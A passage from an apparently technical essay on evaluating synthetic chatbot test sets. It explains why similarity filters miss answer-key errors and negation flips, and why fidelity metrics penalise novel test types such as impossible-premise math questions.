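A similarity filter usually compares only inputs, so two batches with the same inputs get the same score even if every expected answer in one of them is wrong. The house numbers that had turned from a 5 into another convincing digit had this problem, because their expected answer was still 5.

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve, because they make up a larger share of the recorded failures. Suppose 10 of 500 tests have a wrong expected answer, and the chatbot's response never matches it. A chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly will have about 34 recorded failures, of which 10 are errors in the key. One that answers 99% correctly will have about 15, of which two-thirds are errors in the key.

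Golsefid's gates reduce this risk by starting from problems with verified answers and checking that each rewrite preserves them. But a rewrite's answer is only as reliable as the original's. The set has about 41 answer-preserving tests per original problem, so one wrong original answer would produce about 41 wrong tests, all of which could pass the gates.

Embedding the question and answer together might catch an answer of the wrong kind, such as a date where the question asks for an amount, but it would rarely catch a wrong number, such as 42 instead of 48. Solving the problem again by an independent method is more reliable, and a person can then read the cases where the two answers differ.

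### Failures that the reference sample lacks

Fidelity metrics are supposed to penalise anything new. In one of Räisä and colleagues' checks, the real data had five groups and the generator produced up to ten. A fidelity metric's score had to fall when the generator invented groups, and precision, density and probabilistic precision all passed. This is the right behaviour for measuring how well synthetic data imitate real data, but a test generator's invented group could be gibberish or a new kind of fraud, and the score would fall in both cases. Tuning the generator to raise that score will make it less likely to produce either.

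Golsefid's unanswerable questions have impossible premises. The original mathematics problems all have answers, so a generator that only imitated them would be unlikely to write such questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 98% of the original problems correctly but recognised the impossibility in at most 8% of the unanswerable ones. In most of the others, it did the arithmetic and gave a number. Microsoft's much smaller phi4-mini answered only 72% of the originals correctly but recognised 47% of the impossible premises. A filter that kept the tests closest to the originals could therefore have left out the questions on which the weaker model did better.

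### What a better embedding could change

A better embedding could let the usual distances detect some of these defects, either by giving more weight to the one dimension that differs or by placing a reworded copy next to its source. The near-success of α-precision supports this. But an embedding trained only on the reference sample may fail to capture a difference that never occurs in that sample.

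When a rewrite adds or removes "not", the test pairs the new sentence with the answer to the original. Customers write both "I did make this payment" and "I did not make this payment", so even a perfect embedding should score both as typical. A better embedding helps only if the filter compares each rewrite with its own original.

Rare broken tests remain hard to detect at the batch level. Changing the embedding changes D in the formula above but not e, so the remedy is to examine each test individually.

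Comparing inputs cannot correct errors in the answer key, because the inputs do not include the answers the tester wrote. It also cannot determine which new kinds of test to keep. A good embedding may separate gibberish from an unfamiliar fraud, but if both are equally far from every reference message, someone who knows what the chatbot should handle has to choose between them.
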